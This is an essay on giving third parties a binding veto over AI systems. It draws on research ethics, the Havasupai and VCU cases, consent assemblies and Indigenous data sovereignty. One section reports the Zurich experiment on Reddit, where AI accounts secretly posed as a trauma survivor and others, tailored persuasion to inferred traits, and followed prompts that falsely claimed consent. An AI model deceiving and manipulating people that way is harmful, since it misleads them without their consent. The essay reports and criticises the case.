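# Binding vetoes for third parties affected by AI systems

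## What a binding veto is and who would hold it

A binding veto is the power to issue a refusal that the other side must obey, whatever it thinks of the reasons. For an AI system, the other side is the operator, meaning the company, agency or person that runs it. Third parties are the people and groups the system affects who neither operate nor use it. The system may rank them, write to them, depict them or learn from records about them. A few laws give some third parties limited rights to refuse, but mostly the operator and the user decide.

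*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists who write about an "agent" consider two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective, while lawyers consider three: the principal, who gives the instructions; the agent; and the third party with whom the agent deals. Even the legal definition is too narrow for AI, because many third parties never deal with the system at all. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for one user, describes how other people's information enters through mailboxes, shared documents, meeting recordings and headset cameras. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), on an agent that people connect to their email and work chat, calls the result "asymmetric consent": one person switches the system on, and it affects many others.

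Few published designs give affected third parties a way to contest an AI agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and policy documents on AI agents. The agent's use of tools was clearly visible in 40 of them, monitoring records in 37, and a way to contest an action in one. The sample leans towards systems with detailed documentation and covers only what developers publish, so some developers may run complaint channels that they do not describe.

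### A housing office and the people outside it

An invented example helps to tell the parties apart. A city housing office manages its waiting list with an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text). The agent ranks applicants for flats and messages their neighbours to ask for references. The office trained it on the files of former tenants so it could learn which tenancies had gone well.

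This one system affects the applicant, the neighbour, the former tenant, and the district as a whole, whose residents live with the pattern of lettings the agent produces. The applicant is a third party rather than a user, even though the system exists to decide about applicants. The housing officer gives the agent its instructions and reads its output, while the applicant does neither and cannot choose another system.

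### How a veto differs from weaker powers

The neighbour learns that the office plans to have the agent message her about the family next door, and she does not want to be involved. What happens next depends on which power she has.

| Her power | What the office owes her | How her case ends |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | To ask for her view and listen | The office notes her dislike, and the agent messages her |
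| Qualified objection | To stop, unless it shows strong enough grounds | The office argues that references prevent fraud; if that is enough, the agent messages her |
| Explanation | To say why the agent chose her | The agent messages her, and she knows why |
| Appeal | To have someone reconsider | A reviewer may agree with her, after the message has arrived |
| Compensation | To pay for the harm | The agent messages her, and she may get some money |
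| Binding veto | To obey | The agent does not message her |

She makes the decision only in the last row. A qualified objection can have the same result, but someone else weighs her reasons. The holder of a veto (the person or body entitled to use it) need not persuade anyone. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes rights to protection from "power rights", which include authority to withdraw a system's authorisation.

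Data centres are a real case of the first row. According to *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, communities near the sites often report that companies consulted them, but they rarely feel heard. Its test of engagement is whether the outcome changes. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation classes consultation as a form of tokenism.

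Some third parties need something other than a veto. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that someone who disputes a refused loan or a poor grade needs a new decision, not a halt to the model. Most housing applicants are probably in a similar position, since they want a flat and refusing the ranking brings them no closer to one unless the office keeps another route open. Perez sees halting as the remedy when a model errs systematically, but few rules require it. Of 40 AI governance instruments, including laws, standards and company policies, seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and almost all 40 rely on knowledge from the regulated firm. Any passer-by may press the red button to stop an escalator, but on Perez's reading the AI rules give bystanders no such role.

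A power to stop is also narrower than a veto in one respect, because it applies only when there is danger, and the neighbour may object to a message that endangers nobody.

### Consent or payment

Legal theory has an older account of the difference between the last two rows of the table. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates the question of who holds an entitlement from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, which "gives the seller a veto", nobody may take the entitlement unless the holder agrees to the price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. One thing can have both kinds of protection. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell to a private buyer, but not to a government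 that uses compulsory purchase.

The case for liability rules rests largely on the difficulty of getting people's consent in advance. Calabresi and Melamed observe that if people had a property right not to suffer accidents, anyone whose activity might injure others would have to negotiate with them beforehand, and many worthwhile activities would stop. The housing office has a milder version of this problem because it can no longer trace some of its former tenants.

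One argument for property rules is that it is hard to value someone else's loss. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner, Taney, who says his plot is worth $12,000 to him when nearby owners have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and a public valuer has no good way to find out. The neighbour's loss when an agent questions her about her friends doesn't even have a market price.

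A property rule lets the holder sell the entitlement, which advocates of vetoes may dislike. The office could offer the neighbour £50 for her reference, and poorer neighbours would be more likely to accept. A city that objected would have to forbid the sale, which Calabresi and Melamed treat as a third kind of protection, inalienability.

In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) applied the distinction to AI training data and rejected the veto. They simulated a market across China in which hospitals sell data to AI firms, and compared legal regimes by total welfare. Welfare was highest when the buyer was liable for harm, rather than under informed consent. I would not rely on this result for third parties, because the preferences of buyers and sellers came from language models answering choice questions. Patients also do not trade in the simulation, so a patient's wish to refuse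 matters only as far as the simulation counts a harm to that patient.

### What a veto has to specify

Anyone drafting a veto must first decide its scope, meaning what a refusal blocks. The widest veto covers a whole deployment. If the district refuses, the office may not run the agent there. A narrower veto covers a use of data. If the former tenant refuses, the office leaves her file out of training. The narrowest covers a single output or action, such as the applicant's place in the ranking or the message to the neighbour.

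Four more choices go with it: the holder, the default on silence, enforcement and override.

When a veto covers one message to one person, it is easy to say who would hold it. When it covers a district, the holder could be the elected council, the residents by vote or a tenants' association, and these may disagree. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) propose letting tenant councils, tribal governments and other local institutions authorise or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains. They would also let individuals refuse systems that intrude on conscience, without having to prove actual harm. Their proposal would suit the district but do less for a neighbour who simply dislikes being asked. They argue for how American constitutional principles should apply to AI, drawing partly on early modern Protestant political thought, and do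 not describe powers that tenant councils now exercise.

The default on silence is what happens when the holder of a veto doesn't respond. Two vetoes could word the right to refuse identically but have different defaults. Suppose the office writes to every former tenant and one in ten replies. If it can use a tenant's file unless the tenant objects (opt-out), it can train on at least nine files in ten. If it needs the tenant's agreement first (opt-in), it can train on at most one in ten.

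Enforcement is whatever makes the operator comply, from a fine to a technical block on the agent's outgoing messages. Shi and DiFranzo note that a checkpoint placed after a message has gone out records consent too late. A fine for contacting the neighbour also comes too late, unless the prospect of it deters the office.

An override is a lawful way for someone else, such as a minister or a court, to set the veto aside. Without an override, a mistaken or malicious refusal stands, but if the override is too easy to use, the veto holder in effect has only a right to be consulted.

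### A proposal for vetoes over AI research

One of the most direct proposals for binding vetoes comes from a different field, the military use of AI research. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics statements and impact assessments identify harms but give no one the authority to prevent them. They propose institutional vetoes over the transfer and deployment of research, but not over inquiry or publication, and want the communities most exposed to military AI to hold them.

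Their examples of triggers are credible military integration, surveillance that targets marginalised groups, and violations of international law. Review starts at set decision points, such as a licence, a deployment contract or the acceptance of a defence grant. For a grant, university staff have ten days to write a memo on the risks, and a committee must decide within 30 days. If it doesn't, the project may proceed. A sample charter gives the committee eight members: three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and a legal expert. A veto requires five votes. Researchers can appeal to a university board, which can reverse the committee's decision for procedural or factual error. The committee also revisits every veto once a year. Under the contracts, a licensee that breaks the terms can lose its licence, and under the funding rules, a university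 that ignores the committee can lose its eligibility for grants.

The sample charter falls well short of the principle. The two community representatives can start a case, but they need three of the other six votes to win it, and the researchers and the legal expert can together defeat any veto. Silence counts in the project's favour by default. In effect, the committee holds the veto, and the affected community is a minority on it. The paper is also inconsistent about where it draws the line on publication, since one of its model grant conditions would require the committee's review before publication.

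Sahoo and colleagues concede that a veto would not redistribute research funding, make university governance democratic or dismantle the defence industry. They also concede that hostile actors could capture the committees, and that a repository cannot stop someone who has downloaded a model from passing it on. They call for studies of real veto decisions.

The paper's mathematical model is a toy model whose result follows from its assumptions. Harm on a scale from 0 to 100 is H = 100(1 − I), where I is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: the amount of ethics review D, the enforceability of responsibility ρ, and institutional restraint r. Without a veto, ρ equals 0.95ⁿ⁻¹/n for a chain of n actors, which is about 0.13 for the default chain of six. Competition between institutions keeps r at 0.15 under the default settings, so even with full ethics review (D = 1), harm is about 98.

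The model assumes that a veto sets ρ to 1 and r to whatever level the veto enforces. Harm falls to 20 if that level is 0.8 and to zero if it is 1. The equations illustrate the argument but provide no evidence that vetoes work, and they leave out deadlocked committees, licensees that cheat and appeals boards that reverse decisions.

### When one refusal costs someone else

An obvious objection to all such proposals is that one person's refusal can deny others a benefit. If the agent would fill empty flats faster, a district that blocks it keeps some families in hostels for longer. Similarly, if the neighbour was the only person who could give the applicant a reference, her refusal may move the applicant down the list.

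Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The site belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total. Everyone could gain from the sale, but if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, the total price rises above $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, a public body sets the price and the park goes ahead.

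The reply does not account for the people who supply the office's references and files. Without a veto, the office takes these without paying, and the suppliers bear any resulting loss. Calabresi and Melamed stress that giving an entitlement to one side makes that side richer and the other poorer, so letting the office proceed is also a choice about who loses.

The strength of the reply depends mostly on the veto's scope. One former tenant who withdraws her file has very little effect on other people, provided that few do the same. The neighbour's refusal may hurt one applicant, and the office can reduce that harm by accepting an employer's reference or by treating a missing one as neutral. A veto over deployment is harder to defend because it stops the system for everyone, including people who would have chosen it. Sahoo and colleagues answer a related objection, that vetoes slow research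 down, by putting the delay at 30 to 60 days. That figure covers the time a review takes but not the harm from a refusal that stands, which in the housing case would fall on the families in the hostels.

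## Deciding who may refuse: lessons from research ethics

Medical research has given individuals a veto for decades. Anyone invited into a study can refuse without giving a reason, and can leave at any time. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, requires researchers to tell people this in advance, and that they won't lose any benefits to which they are otherwise entitled if they refuse. Researchers can accept this because a refusal removes only one person, and the study goes ahead with others.

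Research rules also restrict the sale of consent. Virginia, for instance, requires consent to be free of "undue inducement" as well as force and fraud. A researcher may pay volunteers for their time, but not so much that the money impairs their judgment about whether to take part.

The right to refuse works because the researcher knows who the subjects are, has few enough of them to ask individually, and asks before starting. It is possible to ask millions of people this way. Van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, report that UK Biobank, a large store of health and genetic data, invited 9.2 million people and recruited about 500,000. Everyone who ignored the invitation stayed out. In 2024 the biobank reported 1,681 withdrawals in total. People who withdraw cannot always take back data already collected, and *An Exploration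 of Ethical Issues in Research in Children's Health* cites the view that there is little consensus on whether they may.

Third parties usually fail at least one of these conditions, and research ethics has a much weaker record with people in that position.

### People whom someone else describes

In the summer of 1998, a father opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had mailed to his daughter, a participant in a long-running twin study. It contained questions about her parents and her twin, reportedly including one on whether her father had suffered from depression. He complained to federal officials that the rest of the family was in effect taking part in research without having agreed to it.

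The officials found that the university's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, had not properly considered whether relatives were subjects too. In January 2000 regulators halted all of the university's research on human subjects, more than a thousand studies according to *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003). Amber reported in *Case at VCU Brings Ethics To Forefront* that the studies resumed by the end of the month, although the last restrictions stayed until spring 2001. The official grounds were administrative, including the board's poor records of how it monitored research, so the suspension that followed from the father's complaint did not establish that he could have refused the questionnaire.

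Many researchers thought the father should have no such power. Dale Hammerschmidt, who directed training in the protection of research subjects at the University of Minnesota, said that many people regarded the daughter's answers as hearsay, which would not make her father a subject. Some researchers stopped collecting data on relatives until the rules became clearer, according to VCU News' *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). The co-director of the university's twin registry warned that requiring consent from every relative could halt valuable work, and said family histories had been essential to showing that breast cancer runs in families.

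It matters a great deal whether the father counts as a subject, because relatives who do not count have no protection under the federal rules, as *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research* points out. The National Human Research Protections Advisory Committee's *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), which was advice and not policy, left the decision to the review board. Under this advice, a mention in the research records does not by itself make someone a subject. The board should consider how much information the researchers collect about the person, how sensitive it is, whether they can record it without identifying him, and how treating him as a subject would affect the original participant. That last factor is the best argument against a veto for the father, who could use it to control what his adult daughter says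 about her own upbringing.

Even a father who counts as a subject may never get the chance to refuse, because a review board can waive consent if the research carries minimal risk, could not practicably proceed without the waiver and would not harm the subject's rights or welfare. The waiver in effect overrides a refusal in advance. Since the Virginia case, the University of Minnesota has at least recorded each waiver formally instead of leaving it implied.

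Genetics makes the problem worse, because a relative's sample can reveal what someone declined to share. Van de Weijer and colleagues describe a method that estimates a missing parent's genes from those of the children and the other parent, and the estimate improves with each additional child. Researchers could therefore reconstruct much of a man's genome even if he refused to give blood. Van de Weijer and colleagues know of no current study using the method that checks why a parent's data are missing. They recommend that researchers never reconstruct the genes of someone who refused or withdrew, and that researchers assume a refusal when they cannot find out.

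### Communities that approve or refuse

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people whose home is in the Grand Canyon, had a tribal council that could speak for them. According to Burger's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009), researchers from Arizona State University presented a diabetes study to the council in March 1990 and met with it several times. The researchers collected blood only after the council approved. In 2003, members discovered that the samples had also been used in studies of schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, which they had not approved. The tribe sued in 2004, according to Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities*.

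No court decided whether the tribe could have refused the later studies, because the parties settled. The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced the agreement on 21 April 2010, the day after a state legislative committee approved it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010), forty-one members received $700,000, or about $17,000 each if they shared it equally. The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reports that they had first asked for tens of millions. The university also agreed to return the remaining blood and to help the tribe raise money for scholarships, a high school and a clinic. One of the researchers has denied wrongdoing.

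This outcome is close to what Calabresi and Melamed call a liability rule, since the tribe got money after the taking, although the two sides negotiated the price. The researchers had sought approval from a suitable holder, but for a narrower purpose than the one they later pursued. The later movement for Indigenous control of data made the scope of an approval a central concern.

The Navajo Nation had already gone further. In 2002, a year before the Havasupai discovery, it placed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction until it had suitable rules of its own. It could enforce the moratorium because researchers need approval from the Nation's review board to work on Navajo land. The veto applied only within that jurisdiction, so a Navajo living in Phoenix could still give a sample at a hospital there. But a woman living on Navajo land could not join a genetic study at home,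 even if she wanted to and the disease under study ran in her family.

The San peoples of southern Africa have no comparable jurisdiction. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of several San men, who had agreed individually, but San leaders objected that nobody had consulted them. In 2017 San leaders in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics, which asks researchers to seek approval from San representatives and lists respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process as its values. The Code is not a statute, and its main sanction is to turn away researchers who break it, so it has much less force over researchers who already have the data than over those who need to return.

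### Emergency research without consent

A patient in cardiac arrest cannot give consent, and treatment may have to start within minutes. A 1996 US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, therefore allows some trials to enrol people without consent. The patients' condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the trial must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, and the trial must be impracticable without this exception.

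The rule partly replaces individual consent with consultation. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come, and must publicise the trial's plans and risks before it starts. The community has no veto, because a review board decides and may approve a trial that most people at the public meetings disliked. If time allows, the researchers must also try to reach a relative of the patient and ask whether they object. A relative who objects at that point keeps the patient out of the trial, and so has more power than the whole community over whether that patient is enrolled.

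Some trials added an opt-out bracelet. In the mid-2000s, residents who did not want to be in a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, could request one, and ambulance crews were to exclude anyone wearing it. This let people refuse without anyone knowing in advance who the patients would be, even though the researchers could not ask them. But the burden was on them to hear about the trial, order the bracelet and wear it every day, and someone passing through the city would probably never have known it existed.

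### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The volunteer moderators forbid undisclosed AI-written comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted such comments there to test how persuasive language models are.

The researchers consulted a faculty ethics committee beforehand. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging", a university spokesperson told 404 Media in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, because the committee has no power to reject a study, according to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research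 Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025). The researchers did not ask the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit for permission.

The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate model inferred members' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories so that the comments could be tailored to them. Its instructions falsely stated that these people had "provided informed consent", so a model that checked its instructions for consent would have got the wrong answer. The moderators say that the researchers had planned to use arguments based on values and switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

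The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, wrote that they would have declined if asked. They complained to the university and asked for an apology, an effort to prevent publication, and a rule requiring researchers to get moderators' permission before interacting with users. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities in future, but it judged the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The committee had no legal authority to stop publication in any case.

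The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, and said that Reddit had banned the accounts. The researchers then decided not to publish, which the university said was their own choice. Pressure from the public and a large company had stopped publication after the moderators' complaint failed to do so. It came too late to protect the people in the experiment, and a small forum without a corporate lawyer would probably have achieved less.

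Because of the reversal, other scientists may never be able to assess the results properly. The moderators replied that the study had not been necessary, because OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. But one of them told Retraction Watch in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that they gladly help researchers, especially those who approach them beforehand.

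In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says the moderators should have had a veto. Research in a community needs the consent of the community's authority, and Hurst regards the moderators as that authority. The principle began with rural communities and also applies to schools. Hurst would also have told the participants afterwards and let each of them remove their data.

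This treats the moderators as the forum's representatives, although its members did not elect them. *Norm repair as an extension to the deliberative dialogue model* (Heitmayer, 2026) analysed interviews with 32 Reddit moderators who together oversaw 123 forums. They prioritised excluding people who argue in bad faith over treating participants equally. That is a reasonable way to keep a discussion civil, but it lets the person who speaks for the group decide who belongs to it. Representatives and members may also disagree about what is acceptable. The forum's moderators accepted OpenAI's use of a downloaded copy in its study, but a member might well object to a company using her posts to test persuasion.

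### Four possible holders

These cases and recent proposals for citizens' panels suggest four kinds of veto holder. For each kind, a veto scheme has to specify who speaks for the group and what a member who disagrees can do.

| Holder | Who speaks for the group | What a dissenting member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual | Nobody | Refuse for herself, though other people's data may still reveal her |
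| An existing community body, such as forum moderators or a tenants' association | Whoever already runs it, whether or not members chose them | Argue from inside, or leave |
| An elected representative, such as a tribal or city council | The winners of an election that was mostly about other things | Vote against them next time |
| A randomly chosen panel | A sample of the people on the invitation list | Opt out alone, if the design allows it |

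A dissenting member may want to refuse when the group has agreed, or to take part when the group has refused. The first is easier to accommodate. Researchers studying the Havasupai needed the council's approval and then blood from individual people, so a member could decline even after the council had agreed. Requiring both group and individual consent protects anyone who wants to stay out, as long as the project can proceed without them.

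A group veto overrides any member who wants to take part, as the Navajo moratorium did for members who wanted genetic research in the Navajo Nation. The justification has to be that her participation would put the others at risk, and that risk varies. A person's genome reveals much more about her relatives than her willingness to debate with a chatbot reveals about anyone else, and a study of a small tribe can stigmatize all its members.

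### Consent assemblies

Random selection is the least familiar of the four. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people decide for a population whether companies may use its data. The assemblies are partly for bystanders whom nobody can ask individually, such as visitors to a house with smart speakers or strangers in the background of a photo. No such assembly exists. The paper presents a theoretical design with two invented scenarios, which an outside expert on citizens' panels checked for realism.

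A regulator or company first submits a written request that describes the proposed use, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, runs the assembly. It is modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and then draw 30 to 200 members from those who accept. The draw matches the population on traits such as age, gender and income. Kyi and colleagues would also balance attitudes to privacy, because an assembly with too few people who value privacy could agree to give it up.

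The assembly's members hear from companies, lawyers and independent experts, then deliberate in small groups and together. They consider one purpose at a time, such as advertising or training a generative model, since a separate assembly for every company would be impractical. They can accept a proposal, accept it with conditions or reject it. After a rejection, the applicant has to bring an updated proposal to another assembly, which should have new members.

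In one of the scenarios, a start-up offers to pay several platforms for images their users uploaded years earlier. Many of the photos show people who never had an account. The platforms cannot trace everyone, so they request an assembly. The data protection authority recruits people who uploaded photos and people who did not. It also holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people, given how AI systems have affected them in the past. The assembly refuses, because nobody who uploaded a photo could have foreseen this use.

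Randomly selected members are a better answer to the first question than the other veto holders. They have no seat to defend and no existing authority over the people they represent, and they can include non-users, whom a platform's own community would leave out. The membership still depends on who is invited and who accepts. The design also doesn't specify what happens if the general assembly accepts a use and the separate one rejects it.

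Kyi and colleagues want individuals who disagree with the collective decision to have a clear way to opt out, and they concede that the group's choice may otherwise erode individual choice. In the image scenario, though, the platforms turned to an assembly because they could not trace the people concerned. An opt-out would help a user who can identify her own account, but a stranger in the background of someone else's photo would first have to find out that the photo exists.

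The larger weakness is that the assembly's refusal is not binding. Under the proposal, regulators and companies that do not follow it should explain why and may consider running a new assembly, so a company could in principle keep asking until a panel agreed. Kyi and colleagues also suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. If 70% voted to refuse, the assembly would make no recommendation, and the design does not say what happens then. Such cases may be rare, since in a study of citizens' assemblies that they cite, 90% of proposed policies had more than 70% support. But as it stands, the proposal is an elaborate form of consultation, and it would become a veto only if a law required the company to obey.

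### Holders for the housing office

The neighbour is the easiest case because she resembles a research subject. The office knows who she is and can ask her before the agent acts, so she should hold the veto over messages sent to her.

If she writes that the applicant's partner drinks, the partner is in the same position as the father in the Virginia twin study. Giving everyone she mentions a veto over her reply would silence her, and the office would have to contact them to ask whether they object. The advisory committee's factors suggest a narrower remedy, in which the office asks only about the tenancy and records nothing about other members of the household.

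The office also knows who the applicant is. If she refuses the ranking, she needs another route, and an officer could assess her by hand without moving her down the list, much as a patient who declines a trial still gets ordinary treatment.

Each former tenant should decide about their own files, and the office should write to them before training. A Danish case shows the risk of telling people later. In 2012, researchers on the iPsych project obtained a waiver of consent to study mental disorders using DNA from blood spots that hospitals had taken from newborns. The people included received a notice only in June 2025, and they could opt out only of future research.

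The office will not find everyone. If it follows van de Weijer and colleagues and treats an unknown answer as a refusal, it will leave out the files of people it cannot find. The agent would then learn mostly from people who stayed at one address, and might unfairly judge applicants who move often. A random panel of former tenants could reasonably decide whether that risk justifies using the missing people's files. The panel would speak for people who had not answered, and it should not be able to override anyone who had refused.

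The elected city council is the obvious holder of the district's veto, but it also runs the housing office and would be vetoing its own project. A tenants' association is more independent, but its members already have homes and do not include the families in hostels. A random panel could include both groups if the organisers invited people from the waiting list and the hostels as well as from residential addresses. Someone other than the housing office would have to run the panel, and the office would have to be barred from calling a new one whenever it disliked the answer.

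A resident who lost the vote would keep her own veto over messages and files. She could not opt out of the effect on the district, because the agent would still influence who moves in next door.

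## Deciding what a refusal covers: lessons from Indigenous data sovereignty

The Havasupai approved a diabetes study, and researchers then used their blood for other purposes. One of the former tenants could have the same trouble if she let the housing office train its ranking agent on her file and later found that the office had sold the trained model to private landlords. Her refusal has to cover uses that nobody has proposed yet.

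Indigenous peoples have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that a people should have authority over data about its members, its land and its knowledge. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) includes census and health records, information about plants and rivers, and oral histories in this data. Governments and other outside institutions already hold most of it, so the claim is largely about what they may do with it.

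People cannot make such a claim through individual consent, because each person speaks only for herself. Suppose a company wants a model that produces speech in a language with few speakers. If one speaker refuses to make recordings, the company can pay another, and the few who agree have in effect decided for everyone. Kukutai (2024) adds, in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, that individual rights give little protection against companies that draw inferences about whole groups.

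Inferences also affect the former tenants, although they are not a people. If most of them let the agent train on their files, it may learn that tenants from a certain estate tend to fall behind on rent. It could then rank someone from that estate lower even though she had kept her own file out.

### What OCAP and CARE let a people refuse

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A committee running a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada drew up the principles in 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains them as follows:

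- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns her personal information.
- **Control:** First Nations are within their rights to seek control over every stage of research that affects them.
- **Access:** they must be able to get data about themselves wherever it is, and may decide who else can.
- **Possession:** they hold the data physically.

The power to refuse comes mostly from control and access, and ownership justifies it. Possession makes a refusal effective. A Nation that keeps survey answers on its own server can refuse by not handing them over, but if a ministry has the answers, the Nation needs the ministry's cooperation. The committee started with "OCA" and soon added possession. According to the Centre, First Nations created OCAP largely because no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information.

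CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. An international group drafted the principles at a workshop in Botswana in 2018 to complement the FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Apart from authority to control, the CARE principles only guide conduct, so a university could follow the other three and still go ahead over an objection. Under these three, data should benefit the people it describes, those who work with it should help communities build their own data skills, and Indigenous peoples should be the ones to assess harms and benefits.

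Of the CARE principles, authority to control comes closest to a veto. Carroll and colleagues write that Indigenous peoples must determine the rules for governing their data. But when someone else holds the data, they want Indigenous peoples to be "actively involved in stewardship decisions", which is weaker than making those decisions. Outsiders hold most Indigenous data, so CARE as written offers something closer to consultation for most of it.

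Neither set of principles binds outsiders by itself, so some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research, and signed data-sharing agreements. These can block a study before it collects anything, and a researcher who breaks the rules risks losing permission to work there. Like the Navajo moratorium, these measures are limited by territory. In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), AI ethicist Michael Running Wolf says a US tribe's sovereignty covers only work within its borders. A company can collect recordings from the web without entering that territory.

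### Te Hiku Media's licence

Tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up the charity Te Hiku Media more than 30 years ago to revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. The charity now builds speech recognition and a pronunciation app called Rongo. Its rules separate four things a person might refuse.

*Collection.* Rongo analyses recordings on the user's own device, and Te Hiku Media receives them only if the user chooses to share them.

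Te Hiku trains its own speech models on the shared recordings. Outsiders can use its tools through the Papa Reo API, but Kukutai reports that they may not use the API to build Māori datasets or mine Māori data.

*Particular outputs and uses.* The same licence rules out surveillance and tracking.

*Commercial reuse.* Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Chandran that it has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He said it was up to Māori whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak Māori.

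Te Hiku objects to certain people training certain models, not to AI in general, so a veto that could only accept or reject "AI" would be no use to it.

The rules take the form of a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word that roughly means guardianship. People who submit data remain its guardians, and Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* also protects models and tools made from the data. Otherwise, a company could discard the recordings and keep a model trained on them.

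Anyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement. Te Hiku enforces it, and could presumably cut off a user who broke it and sue for breach of contract. But the agreement binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't restrict a company that finds Māori speech on a video site instead.

Parts of the licence are also vague. It bars anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles, and Te Hiku describes it as a "living license" that will change over time. This helps the guardian respond to new uses, but outsiders may struggle to tell in advance what it allows, so a city office would need a more exact list.

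### Labels and social licences

Local Contexts, an organisation that develops tools for Indigenous cultural heritage, also began with licences. In 2008 it started work on a set modelled on Creative Commons, the standard licences for sharing creative work. Local Contexts' *TK Licenses* explains that the most pressing cases involved material whose copyright the community did not hold. For example, someone who recorded a song in 1890 might have owned the recording, in which case the singers' descendants could not license it.

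Local Contexts turned to labels instead. A community attaches a digital tag to material in a museum, library or database to say where the material came from and how others should treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have put labels on wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. A community can use the *BC Consent Non-Verified (BC CNV)* label to state that nobody obtained proper consent for the data.

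Kukutai notes that the labels are not legally enforceable. A company that ignores one faces no consequences unless an archive refuses to deal with it. A label can still stop a careful researcher who would otherwise not know that anyone objected, and it stays with the material after the people who collected it have gone. A New Zealand government innovation lab combines the two approaches. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* makes the Kaitiakitanga licence the default for Māori cultural content, and staff embed the licence's wording in the image, report or video itself.

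Social licensing is an attempt to extend collective control of data beyond Indigenous peoples. *Reimagining Data Governance for AI* (Verhulst, Zable and colleagues, 2025) sets out a toolkit for it that The GovLab, a research centre, developed with the French development agency. As the IDSD Network summarises it, a community works out its preferences about the reuse of its data, records them in an enforceable agreement, and then looks for ways to uphold the agreement. The licence blocks whatever the agreement lists. The community can revisit the terms, which suits AI better than a form signed once.

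How to enforce these agreements is still unsettled. The options include contracts, community oversight and certification, and the report calls for pilot projects to find out what works. Until a funder or regulator requires an agreement, a company can decline to negotiate one, and the penalty for breaching one depends on its terms.

### Te reo Māori in Whisper

All these tools work best before someone copies the data. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes its training on 680,000 hours of audio, and the published statistics list 1,381 of those hours as Māori. In *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected on behalf of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language project. OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment.

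The figure of 1,381 hours is uncertain. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* lists all of it as data for translating speech into English and none as data for transcription. The paper also reports that most of its supposedly Welsh translation data was English that automatic language detection had mislabelled. It reports no similar check for Māori, so the true amount could be lower, or higher if some Māori speech was labelled as another language.

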